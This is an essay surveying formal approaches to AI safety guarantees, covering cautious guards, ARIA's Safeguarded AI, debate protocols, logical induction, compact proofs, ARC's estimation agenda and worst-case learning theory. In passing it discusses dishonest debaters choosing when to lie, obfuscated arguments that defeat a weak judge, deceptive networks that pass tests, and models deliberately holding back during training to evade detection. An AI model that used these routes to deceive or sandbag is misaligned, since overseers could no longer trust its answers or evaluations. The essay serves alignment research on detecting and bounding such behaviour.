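A guard is no use if it has its own goals and understates the risk of actions that serve them. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a predictor called Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Scientist AI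 learns from statements that are demonstrably true or false, whereas commercial models imitate people.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie when it expressed high confidence. He also argued that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Kosoy's argument that human values are a small target has the same form but a more pessimistic conclusion. Both arguments depend on how training selects among the possibilities. If pursuing goals helps a system make better predictions, as Byrnes suspects, training could favour predictors with goals even though they are rare.

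LawZero's formal case is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026), which argues that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. Its guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise inside the predictor, but they don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. For example, someone could ask an honest predictor which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, carry out that plan, and repeat.

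### Can anyone model people well enough?

The main objection to this approach is that no world model is good enough for a proof to mean much. Andrew Dickson argues in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we don't have anything close to complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even if we did, Dickson argues, it would be very difficult to get models and data on initial conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared one demand for a biological world model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

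Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of 0%, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a model should include its own uncertainty. This answers the complaint that the model has to be complete. But as uncertainty grows, the bound on harm rises, and the machine in the DNA example would refuse more harmless sequences.

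Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible, because the AI would need one itself. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to cause harm has to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every way a proposed plan could cause harm. The AI's model may also be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit.

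Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge an assumption that is written down, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model specify a set of things each person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier check all of them. This approach has the same weakness as an incomplete model, which works the same way. If an AI drafts a speech and the set includes a riot after any speech, the verifier must reject every draft. If the modeller rules out riots after mild speeches, the proof depends on an unproved claim about psychology.

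Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann writes that the approach is for AI that may be unsafe to deal with directly because it could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would soundly approximate human psychology, or specify that the AI must not exploit it. This is a good question, because an error in the model of people would matter most for these systems. Another comment called the hope of sound and informative approximations "risible", and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitoring remark is mistaken because the guarantee is relative to a model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

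### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. By April 2025, nine teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a theory project by Kosoy, which is now closed.

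The plan then changed twice. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

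In 2026 ARIA cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

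Its results so far are mostly foundational. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and is now working with companies to test uses of AI. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices, and systems for containing AI agents.

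ARIA gave two reasons for the change, and neither was that the critics were right about world models. But the critics' objection is weakest for software, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Verification is also advancing quickly there. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. A proof assistant checks the proofs, so people need to examine only the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves.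 The world model here describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. To verify an AI's medical or political advice, someone would need a comparable description of the people who might follow it.

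## Guarantees about oversight, beliefs and trained networks

Debate, like a verifier with a world model, is a way to check advice that people can't evaluate themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows much less than either decides which one wins. Proponents hope that the honest side will have the advantage if developers train both systems to win.

### Debate before a weaker judge

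Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved a theorem about an idealised version. For example, a judge may want to know whether White can force a win from a certain chess position within 40 moves. A complete winning strategy must deal with every sequence of replies by Black. With 30 possible replies to each move, there are about 10⁵⁹ sequences, far too many for the judge to read. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, the debater who was right wins. The theorem extends this idea to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

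Perfect play is a very strong assumption. As *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes, the 2018 result gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise when their computing power is limited, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If it has to name the false step, it will guess wrong 99.9% of the time. If debaters only have to assert that there is a mistake somewhere, any debater can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

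In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power in a method called doubly-efficient debate. It starts from a procedure that people could follow to answer the question if they had enough time, including every human judgment it requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one debater works through the procedure bit by bit and states the probability of each next bit. If the other debater accepts the probability, the protocol draws the bit at random and moves on. If the other debater disputes it, the debate stops and the judge checks only that probability, using fresh human judgments. Both debaters can carry out every step, so neither can hide a flaw from the other.

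The judge can't detect very small errors, which may add up. To keep the total error of a 1,000-step procedure below 0.1, the judge may have to notice an error of 0.0001 in a single step, which takes on the order of 100 million human judgments. The 2023 theorem therefore assumes that small errors in the judgments have a limited effect on the result. If changing every judgment's probability by δ changes the result by at most 2δ, the judge only has to notice errors of 0.05, which takes about 400 judgments.

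Doubly-efficient debate still applies only to questions where the debaters can carry out the whole human procedure. The prover-estimator protocol, which the same three researchers published in 2025, lets an AI break a question down in its own way. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The estimator never has to find the flaw in an argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false, it can give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it can't show that any of these figures is wrong. The probability that all 1,000 steps hold is only about 37%, so the argument doesn't convince the judge.

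An honest prover with a correct 1,000-step argument could lose in the same way, because it can only show that each figure is too low by a thousandth. The theorem therefore requires the honest side to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. For example, a conclusion that needs only 600 of 1,000 subclaims to be true is hardly affected if one of them is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* equates stability with fractional block sensitivity, which roughly counts the separate ways to overturn a conclusion. When all 1,000 subclaims are true, it is 1,000 for an argument that needs all of them and about 2.5 for one that needs 600. Mathematical proofs usually need every step, so this condition excludes many of the arguments that people trust most, unless the prover can find a more robust version.

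Even a stable argument doesn't make every answer honest. AISI says the protocol achieves honesty in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium the theorem describes. With ε = 0.001, an AI that answers a million questions could be dishonest 1,000 times, and a misaligned AI might choose when. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a debater might see a decisive counterargument and not use it, so that training never reinforces using such counterarguments.

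Experiments so far give limited support for debate. According to AISI, tests with language models have used protocols like the original one, not the newer probabilistic ones, and researchers have struggled to show any benefit from debates longer than two turns. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study in which weak models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability was too large. *How to Avoid Debate* instead gives protocols in which a single AI, with no opposing debater, proves to a weak verifier that it has carried out a computation correctly, even when the computation relies on outside judgments.

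### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

The estimator in a debate needs sensible probabilities for claims it has no time to settle. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even those nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defined what would make such probabilities reasonable.

The definition of a logical inductor uses an imaginary market. Each day, an algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays 1 if its statement is true. A separate process proves theorems one after another. A trader is any efficient program that buys and sells at these prices. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way the open statements could turn out, given the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit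 while its possible gains grow without limit. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

Suppose the market always charges 0.30 for a share in the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7. A trader can sell one share, wait until somebody computes that digit, and then sell a share in another. It gains 0.20 per share on average, or about 200 after 1,000 shares, and it can limit its losses by starting with small bets and raising them only out of its winnings. No trader can keep doing this forever against a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices for such claims must approach 0.10, long before anyone computes the digits.

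Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist. Their algorithm gives every possible trader a budget and sets prices the way Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models does.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy makes four complaints about logical induction. It only covers beliefs, whereas she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. It gives no useful rate of convergence, and it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she says is bound to be astronomically inefficient. It isn't designed to run on a realistic computer. And it doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

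She objects that the theory leaves out goals, but a theory of belief could still be one part of a theory of agents. The lack of a rate is more serious. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. An algorithm could therefore set absurd prices for a billion years and still meet the definition.

Kosoy proposes metacognitive agents instead. Such an agent acts in the outside world but can also run any program and observe the output. Mistakes in the outside world may be permanent, but running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computation by trial and error. It could then use this knowledge to plan in environments with traps, where finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

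Results about automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, suggest how this learning might work. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the automaton on inputs it chooses and gets a counterexample whenever it guesses wrong. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the number of states. An agent that has to predict a program's outputs gets these counterexamples automatically, because each wrong prediction is a counterexample. Kosoy listed this idea in 2023 as a starting point for research. The idea did not yet come with a regret bound for such an agent.

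### Proofs about one network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved theorems about the weights of particular trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

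With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy but would be impossible for a language model. A compact proof relies on how the network works. These networks put more attention on larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. We can therefore check, for each possible largest number, that the network would still copy it when the other numbers interfere as much as possible, which takes far fewer cases. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing these proofs and found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave tighter limits on its accuracy.

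The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network's weights that have no apparent purpose. A proof must allow for all of them pushing the output in the same direction. If 1,000 irregularities each change the output by 0.01 up or down, they change it by 10 in the worst case, but typically by only about 0.3 if their directions are independent. The errors also compound from layer to layer, so a proof about a large network could easily give a bound too loose to be useful.

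### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to treat such irregularities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This gives up certainty in exchange for much better estimates. Michael Winer describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). As a network trains, another program builds an explanation of the structure in the network's weights. An estimator uses this explanation to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and developers train the network until the estimate is low enough.

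The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure helps in estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe. In the example, a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply them.

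ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that understanding a network is never a worse way to estimate its average output than running it on random inputs. Let M(c, x) be the network's output on input x in answer to question c. If we average the outputs for N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The principle states that for every kind of network there is an estimator G, which takes about as long as N runs of the network, such that

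average over c of (G(c) − mean of M(c, x))² ≤ (1/N) · average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The mean and variance are over random inputs x. G may consult an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights. The average is over many questions because an explanation for only one question could contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define. Informally, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined is like the behaviour it has. In Winer's example, a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to −20. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, so it gives an estimate of −0.02. A mechanistic estimator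 might start by assuming that scores are balanced and independent of one another. The unchecked numbers then have an expected total of zero, so the estimate is −20/2³⁰, or about −0.00000002. The true average is within 0.0001 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

It would have been far worse if nearly all the scores had been +1. ARC answers that such a pattern would have a reason, and that the explanation should include it. Winer says the independence assumption is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

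The same rule matters for a deceptive model. If a network behaves well on a million test inputs, sampling provides evidence that it behaves well in general. A mechanistic estimator can predict this only if the explanation accounts for the good behaviour.

There may be no way to find the explanation in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, adding to it whenever the network learns something. If this takes as much computation as training does, it doubles the total computation.

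### Results so far

ARC's clearest success is with networks whose weights are random. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network. For a fixed number of layers and a large enough width of n neurons, it reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised the code. It could also estimate probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, in some cases to within 30%.

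*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that the method breaks down as networks get deeper. The method also relies on the weights being random, and trained networks are much harder. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that a serious attempt to understand one with 432 parameters failed. ARC doesn't need people to understand a network, since a program would read the explanation, but it has no general way to produce explanations automatically.

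A conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle has already failed. With N samples, sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. This would have given AI systems an exact target to search for in place of the undefined word "mechanistic". After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* and checked in Lean. They consider it only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which is weaker and isn't refuted by the counterexample. Nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until "mechanistic" has a definition.

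David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became very sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi points out that some regularities have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does. If an explanation can treat that as a basic fact, it might also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one, and could therefore miss deception. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the explanation must now account for everything the network computes, and may take only facts about the data as given. Those facts should be as simple as possible, and a claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but it requires much more of the explanations.

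Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

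### What the Alignment Project asks for

AISI's Alignment Project, a funding programme for alignment research, invites proposals on several of these gaps. It wants researchers to test a probabilistic debate protocol on existing language models and measure how small input changes affect the result. It also wants models that deliberately hold back during training, so that researchers can test ways of catching them. AISI asks whether learning theory can be used to determine when training has converged, and whether a debate protocol could refuse unsafe questions and still have bounded regret. Another problem, which closely matches Kosoy's metacognitive agents, is to formalise an agent that can run computations internally, find an efficient way for it to learn how those computations behave, and prove a regret bound.

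### The programmes compared

| Programme | Guarantee | Object | Cases | Main assumptions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regret bounds | Average loss per step goes to zero | Learning algorithm | Every environment in a class, or an average over a prior | The truth is in the class, and there are no traps or the environment resets | Well developed for bandits and small Markov decision processes |
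| Delegation | Low regret in a single run with traps | Learning algorithm | Every hypothesis on a finite list | The list includes the truth, and the advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Theorem from 2019, useful for a handful of hypotheses |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Nearly as much safety or reward as the advisor achieves | Learning algorithm | Every environment that fits the assumptions | The advisor's policy is learnable, and the agent can measure similarity perfectly | Theorems from 2024 and 2025; detectors did poorly in a simple game |
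| Quantilization | Expected cost at most 1/q times the base policy's | Decision rule | Every cost that is never negative | The base policy is trustworthy, and costs of separate decisions add up | Proved; mixed results in small simulations |
| Hippocratic principle | Little or no harm compared with the user acting alone | Protocol for an AI and its user | An average over worlds the AI thinks possible | The AI predicts well, and the user estimates risks well | One informal protocol |
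| Pessimistic agents and imitators | New kinds of event stay unlikely if they are unlikely under the advisor | Learning algorithm | For agents, all events up to a chosen complexity | The truth is among the hypotheses | Proved for ideal learners; no practical version |
| Incomplete models | Nearly the best reward the agent could have secured by knowing the model | Learning algorithm | Every environment the true model allows | At least one model is true, and planning problems reset | Bounds for bandits and episodes; an efficient algorithm for one special case |
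| Nayebi's corrigibility | The agent waits for human approval | Utility function | One round, or many with very heavy discounting | The agent maximises exactly this utility | Proved for simple games |
| Generalization bounds | Limited extra error on new examples | Trained model | An average over examples like the training data | Conditions stay the same | Informative for some models with billions of parameters |
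| Guaranteed safe AI | The output meets a specification | A system or one of its outputs | Everything the world model allows | The world model and specification are accurate | Strong for some software; early elsewhere |
| Bengio's cautious guard | The true risk is no higher than the guard's estimate | Each proposed action | All actions and times together, with high probability | The true theory is on the list, and the guard calculates exactly | Proved; tested on a toy bandit |
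| Prover-estimator debate | Honest answers to nearly all questions | Trained debaters | An average over questions | Honest arguments are stable, and training converges | Theorem from 2025; experiments used older protocols |
| Logical induction | No efficient trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk | Beliefs about mathematics | All efficient traders, in the limit | Time and computing power don't matter | Proved in 2016; far too slow to use |
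| Compact proofs | Minimum accuracy | One trained network | An average over all inputs | The network runs as the proof describes | Done for transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers |
| Matching sampling principle | Estimates at least as good as sampling | One network and its explanation | An average over questions | Patterns have explanations that a program can find | Works for wide random networks |

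Whether a company could use a result on its existing systems depends on what the result is about. A theorem about a learning algorithm covers every agent that the algorithm might produce, but companies don't run these algorithms. Compact proofs and ARC's estimates are about an actual network, so they could apply to existing systems, but each new set of weights needs a new proof or explanation. Guards and verifiers avoid both problems because they check outputs, but they need a model of what those outputs will do in the world.

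The programmes also rely on different sources of knowledge about what is dangerous. Delegation, quantilization and debate take it from people, so they can repeat a mistake that everyone makes. A cautious guard takes it from a list of theories and loses its guarantee if the true one is missing. ARC's estimator would determine a network's behaviour from its weights, but it would still need a definition of catastrophe. Winer considers the choice of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

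Finally, a guarantee that holds on average may provide little information about rare cases, and a catastrophe is likely to be rare. Bengio's bound covers every action, but an agent restricted by it may be able to do very little. ARC hopes to avoid both problems by estimating the probability of rare failures directly, which would make an average informative even about events that no test has produced.

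## Whether worst-case theory is the right standard

A guarantee that covers more cases is harder to prove and usually leaves the agent less freedom to act. In 2018, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, who had proposed quantilization, argued about this trade-off in the comments on Kosoy's agenda.

### Two buttons and a time limit

Kosoy asked Taylor to imagine a panel with two indistinguishable buttons. One sends whoever presses it to heaven, the other sends them to hell, and anyone who presses neither within a minute also goes to hell. Two possible worlds fit this description, and no agent can do well in both, as with the earlier machine with one fatal button. Kosoy asked what assumption would rule out these worlds.

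Taylor would rule out neither. On this view, the agent should have a good prior and maximise expected utility, as AIXI does, with no guarantee of doing well across a broad class of worlds. Suppose that experience with other panels makes the agent 90% confident that button A leads to heaven. Taylor's agent presses A, and is certain to go to hell if B is the right button. An agent optimised for the worst case would toss a coin, ignoring its evidence from the other panels.

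Rather than recommend the coin, Kosoy wants an assumption about the world that makes a guarantee possible, because she thinks a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligence works. Taylor replied that a guarantee of eventually optimal behaviour can suit a bounded optimisation problem but not steering a civilisation. Learning theory might suggest which prior to use, but Taylor didn't expect it to directly produce an algorithm people would be happy to trust with big decisions.

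### Unfounded fears and unexplained success

Relying on a prior has a drawback that Kosoy sees in AIXI. AIXI may never press a harmless button if its prior makes pressing it look disastrous. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia and says it often makes agents with simple priors do very poorly in particular worlds.

Demanding good behaviour in every world causes the opposite problem. In some conceivable world, touching a hot stove for the thousandth time brings a great reward. An agent that must approach optimal behaviour in all worlds can therefore never stop testing the stove.

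Kosoy argued that good average performance doesn't explain success in our one universe. Taylor answered that evolution tried many priors and kept those that worked, but accepted that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe for a creature with limited computing power. Both thought that some feature of our world makes learning possible. Kosoy wanted to state it as an assumption in a theorem, while Taylor would have let it enter through the prior.

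Kosoy also thought that some optimism is rational, and cited the history of science. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. Physicists worried seriously only when they could name a specific danger, such as Edward Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to discuss it if one of those experiments had destroyed the world. Teller's worry also supports Taylor's view, since physicists addressed it with calculations before the first test.

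### Worlds that are safe to explore

One could assume that the world is favourable enough to learn in safely, which is a middle option between a guarantee for every world and no guarantee at all. Kosoy's first version of this assumption was that a single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and that large numbers of people rarely coordinate on something untried. Human history would then resemble episodic learning, with each life as an episode. She said this hypothesis is not encouraging about AI, but later called that remark very speculative.

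Taylor objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning, and gave the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy replied that, as far as she knew, governments acted only once some damage was apparent. The history partly supports both of them. Chemists predicted the damage in 1974 and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the international treaty came in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

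Kosoy then proposed a condition with several stages. A weak learner explores first, with only a small chance per year of entering a trap. A more powerful learner then takes over and uses the knowledge the first one gathered to keep its own risk small. The same holds for every later learner. Suppose there are three stages, with a risk of one in a million per year for 10,000 years, then one in 100,000 for 1,000 years, then one in 1,000 for ten years. Each stage adds about 1%, so the total risk is about 3%. But if the third learner gained no useful knowledge of its new dangers from the earlier stages, its risk might be one in ten per year, which is 65% over ten years.

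Taylor doubted that our world meets this condition, because exploring our current stage fully would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite, since humanity already knows enough from earlier stages to avoid nuclear war without trying it. She pointed out that some learning algorithms sample a hypothesis from their current beliefs and follow the best policy for it, so they don't have to test what they already know.

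Taylor considered an algorithm that draws hypotheses at random, according to their probability, and acts on them. If it gave a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because war would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time, it would have a 5% chance of starting a war at each draw. If its beliefs stayed the same, it would be more likely than not to have started one within 14 draws. Kosoy's delegation algorithm also draws hypotheses at random, but it would ask its advisor before acting on this one.

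Kosoy's reply was that the agent should discard the hypothesis in favour of war, because the policy it starts with would do badly if that hypothesis were true. She suggested a formula for such an optimistic prior. Leaving out a parameter that makes the agent's choices slightly random, it is

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · regret in μ).

Here ξ₀(μ) is the original probability of world μ, ξ(μ) is the adjusted one, and β sets the degree of optimism. The regret is calculated for the policy that is best under the adjusted probabilities, so the probabilities and the policy must be consistent with each other.

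Suppose that refraining from war loses 0.5 if war is good, starting a war loses 1 if war is bad, and β is 10. If the agent refrains, the formula lowers the probability that war is good from 5% to about 0.04%, and refraining is the best policy. But there is a second solution, in which the agent starts a war and the formula raises that probability to 99.9%, which makes starting a war the best policy. Kosoy considered keeping only some of the solutions, and a rule that gave enough weight to the original probabilities would choose the peaceful one. But an agent that adjusts its beliefs to suit its policy can clearly go badly wrong.

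Taylor called the formula a hack because it has the agent assume the world is generally favorable to it, without specifying how. Taylor thought it would be better to list the features of our universe that make traps avoidable. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and the predictable effects of an action mostly stay local and fade. Small things often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. When a small change has large, predictable effects, as in a computer, someone usually built and maintains the system, so at least some agents can understand it.

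Kosoy found the list reasonable. She summarised several of its items as the assumption that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, provided that nobody applies too much optimisation power. The assumption plausibly describes most of history. But an advanced AI would apply far more optimisation power than any person has, so the assumption is least reliable for advanced AI, which is the case alignment researchers most need it to cover.

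### Assumptions that learning needs

In a related 2021 dispute under Abram Demski's post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Rohin Shah complained that theories of why neural networks generalize avoid assumptions about the real world. Some assumption is necessary, because a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits can also memorise the same images with random labels, and it then does no better than chance on new images. A theory based only on the network and its training method can't distinguish the two cases.

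The simple generalization bound from earlier does distinguish them. A standard collection of digits has 60,000 training images. Recording a random label for each takes about 200,000 bits, so a network that reproduces nearly any such set of labels needs a description at least that long. The bound then allows a gap of 107 percentage points between the error rates on training images and new ones, so it guarantees nothing. If a network described in 5,000 bits fits the true labels, the bound is 17 points. The assumption about the world is that a short description fits the data, which we can check after training, though the bound doesn't explain why one does.

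Demski replied that using incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, also relies on an assumption about reality. They are useful because simple behaviour at a large scale often arises from complicated behaviour at a small one. An engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler without following each molecule. Incomplete models would be useless in a world where nobody could predict anything without simulating every particle. They would also fail in a world where the agent's expectations caused the opposite to happen.

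This largely convinced Shah, who restated the assumption as being that some incomplete model is good enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound. Shah still thought the work had made little progress towards claims about how an AI's goals hold up in new situations. Demski did not claim the work would produce anything competitive with neural networks.

The new assumption is much weaker than the claim that some hypothesis describes the world exactly, but the usual way to confirm it for a given task is to find such a model. Engineers can do this for a boiler, but nobody has done it for national politics. If the agent must learn which model is true, it needs a world where it can do so safely, which brings back the problem of favourable worlds.

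Shah and Demski also discussed which inputs a requirement should cover. Shah would ask for acceptable behaviour on all inputs reasonably likely in practice, and treat "all inputs" as a goal to work towards, since he doesn't expect anyone to fully understand a large network. A commenter in the discussion mentioned an intermediate standard from robustness research, requiring good performance in the worst case within a limited set of changed conditions. Demski thought this might be more feasible but would have a drawback.

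A standard based on likely inputs works well unless someone is looking for the unlikely ones. For example, a user might ask a safety judge only about the one chemical it gets wrong. AISI lists an adversary's worst-case prompt as one way a model that did well in training might act unsafely.

### Lower bounds on agreement

Worst-case theory also produces negative results. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A person and an AI each have a prior over the D possible states of a task, and each estimates a quantity between 0 and 1, such as how good an outcome is. They exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

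If they start with the same prior, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however large D is. With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, ignoring constants. Nayebi drops the shared prior and proves an upper bound of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²).

The second term is 10,000, but the first can be far larger. A task with 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion states, and at a thousand messages per second the exchange would take 35 years. For M tasks and N agents, the bound is of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Going from one task and two agents to ten tasks and three agents multiplies this bound's second term by about 17,000.

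These figures are for one protocol, so they don't show that every protocol is slow. Nayebi's lower bound does apply to every protocol. With enough tasks or agents, no protocol can always align the agents efficiently, even if they have unlimited computing power. When agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, Nayebi's upper bound becomes exponential in D. In one version, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

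In slides for a May 2025 talk, Nayebi concluded from this that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, developers should avoid it in practice, where agents malfunction or don't cooperate. He recommends choosing tasks carefully, steering a model through a smaller set of tasks when possible, and training it on human preferences early so that it starts with beliefs closer to people's. He also argues that brain-computer interfaces won't solve alignment by themselves, because people and machines might have to exchange too many bits.

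The principle is persuasive for a single problem, since imperfect agents are unlikely to do better than ideal ones on the same task. But a lower bound of this kind concerns the hardest problems in a class. Nayebi calls the setting "best-case", which is true of the agents but not of the tasks and priors they might face. Real people and AI systems may never meet the hardest combinations of tasks and priors. They may also need less agreement, as Nayebi points out by comparing making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant.

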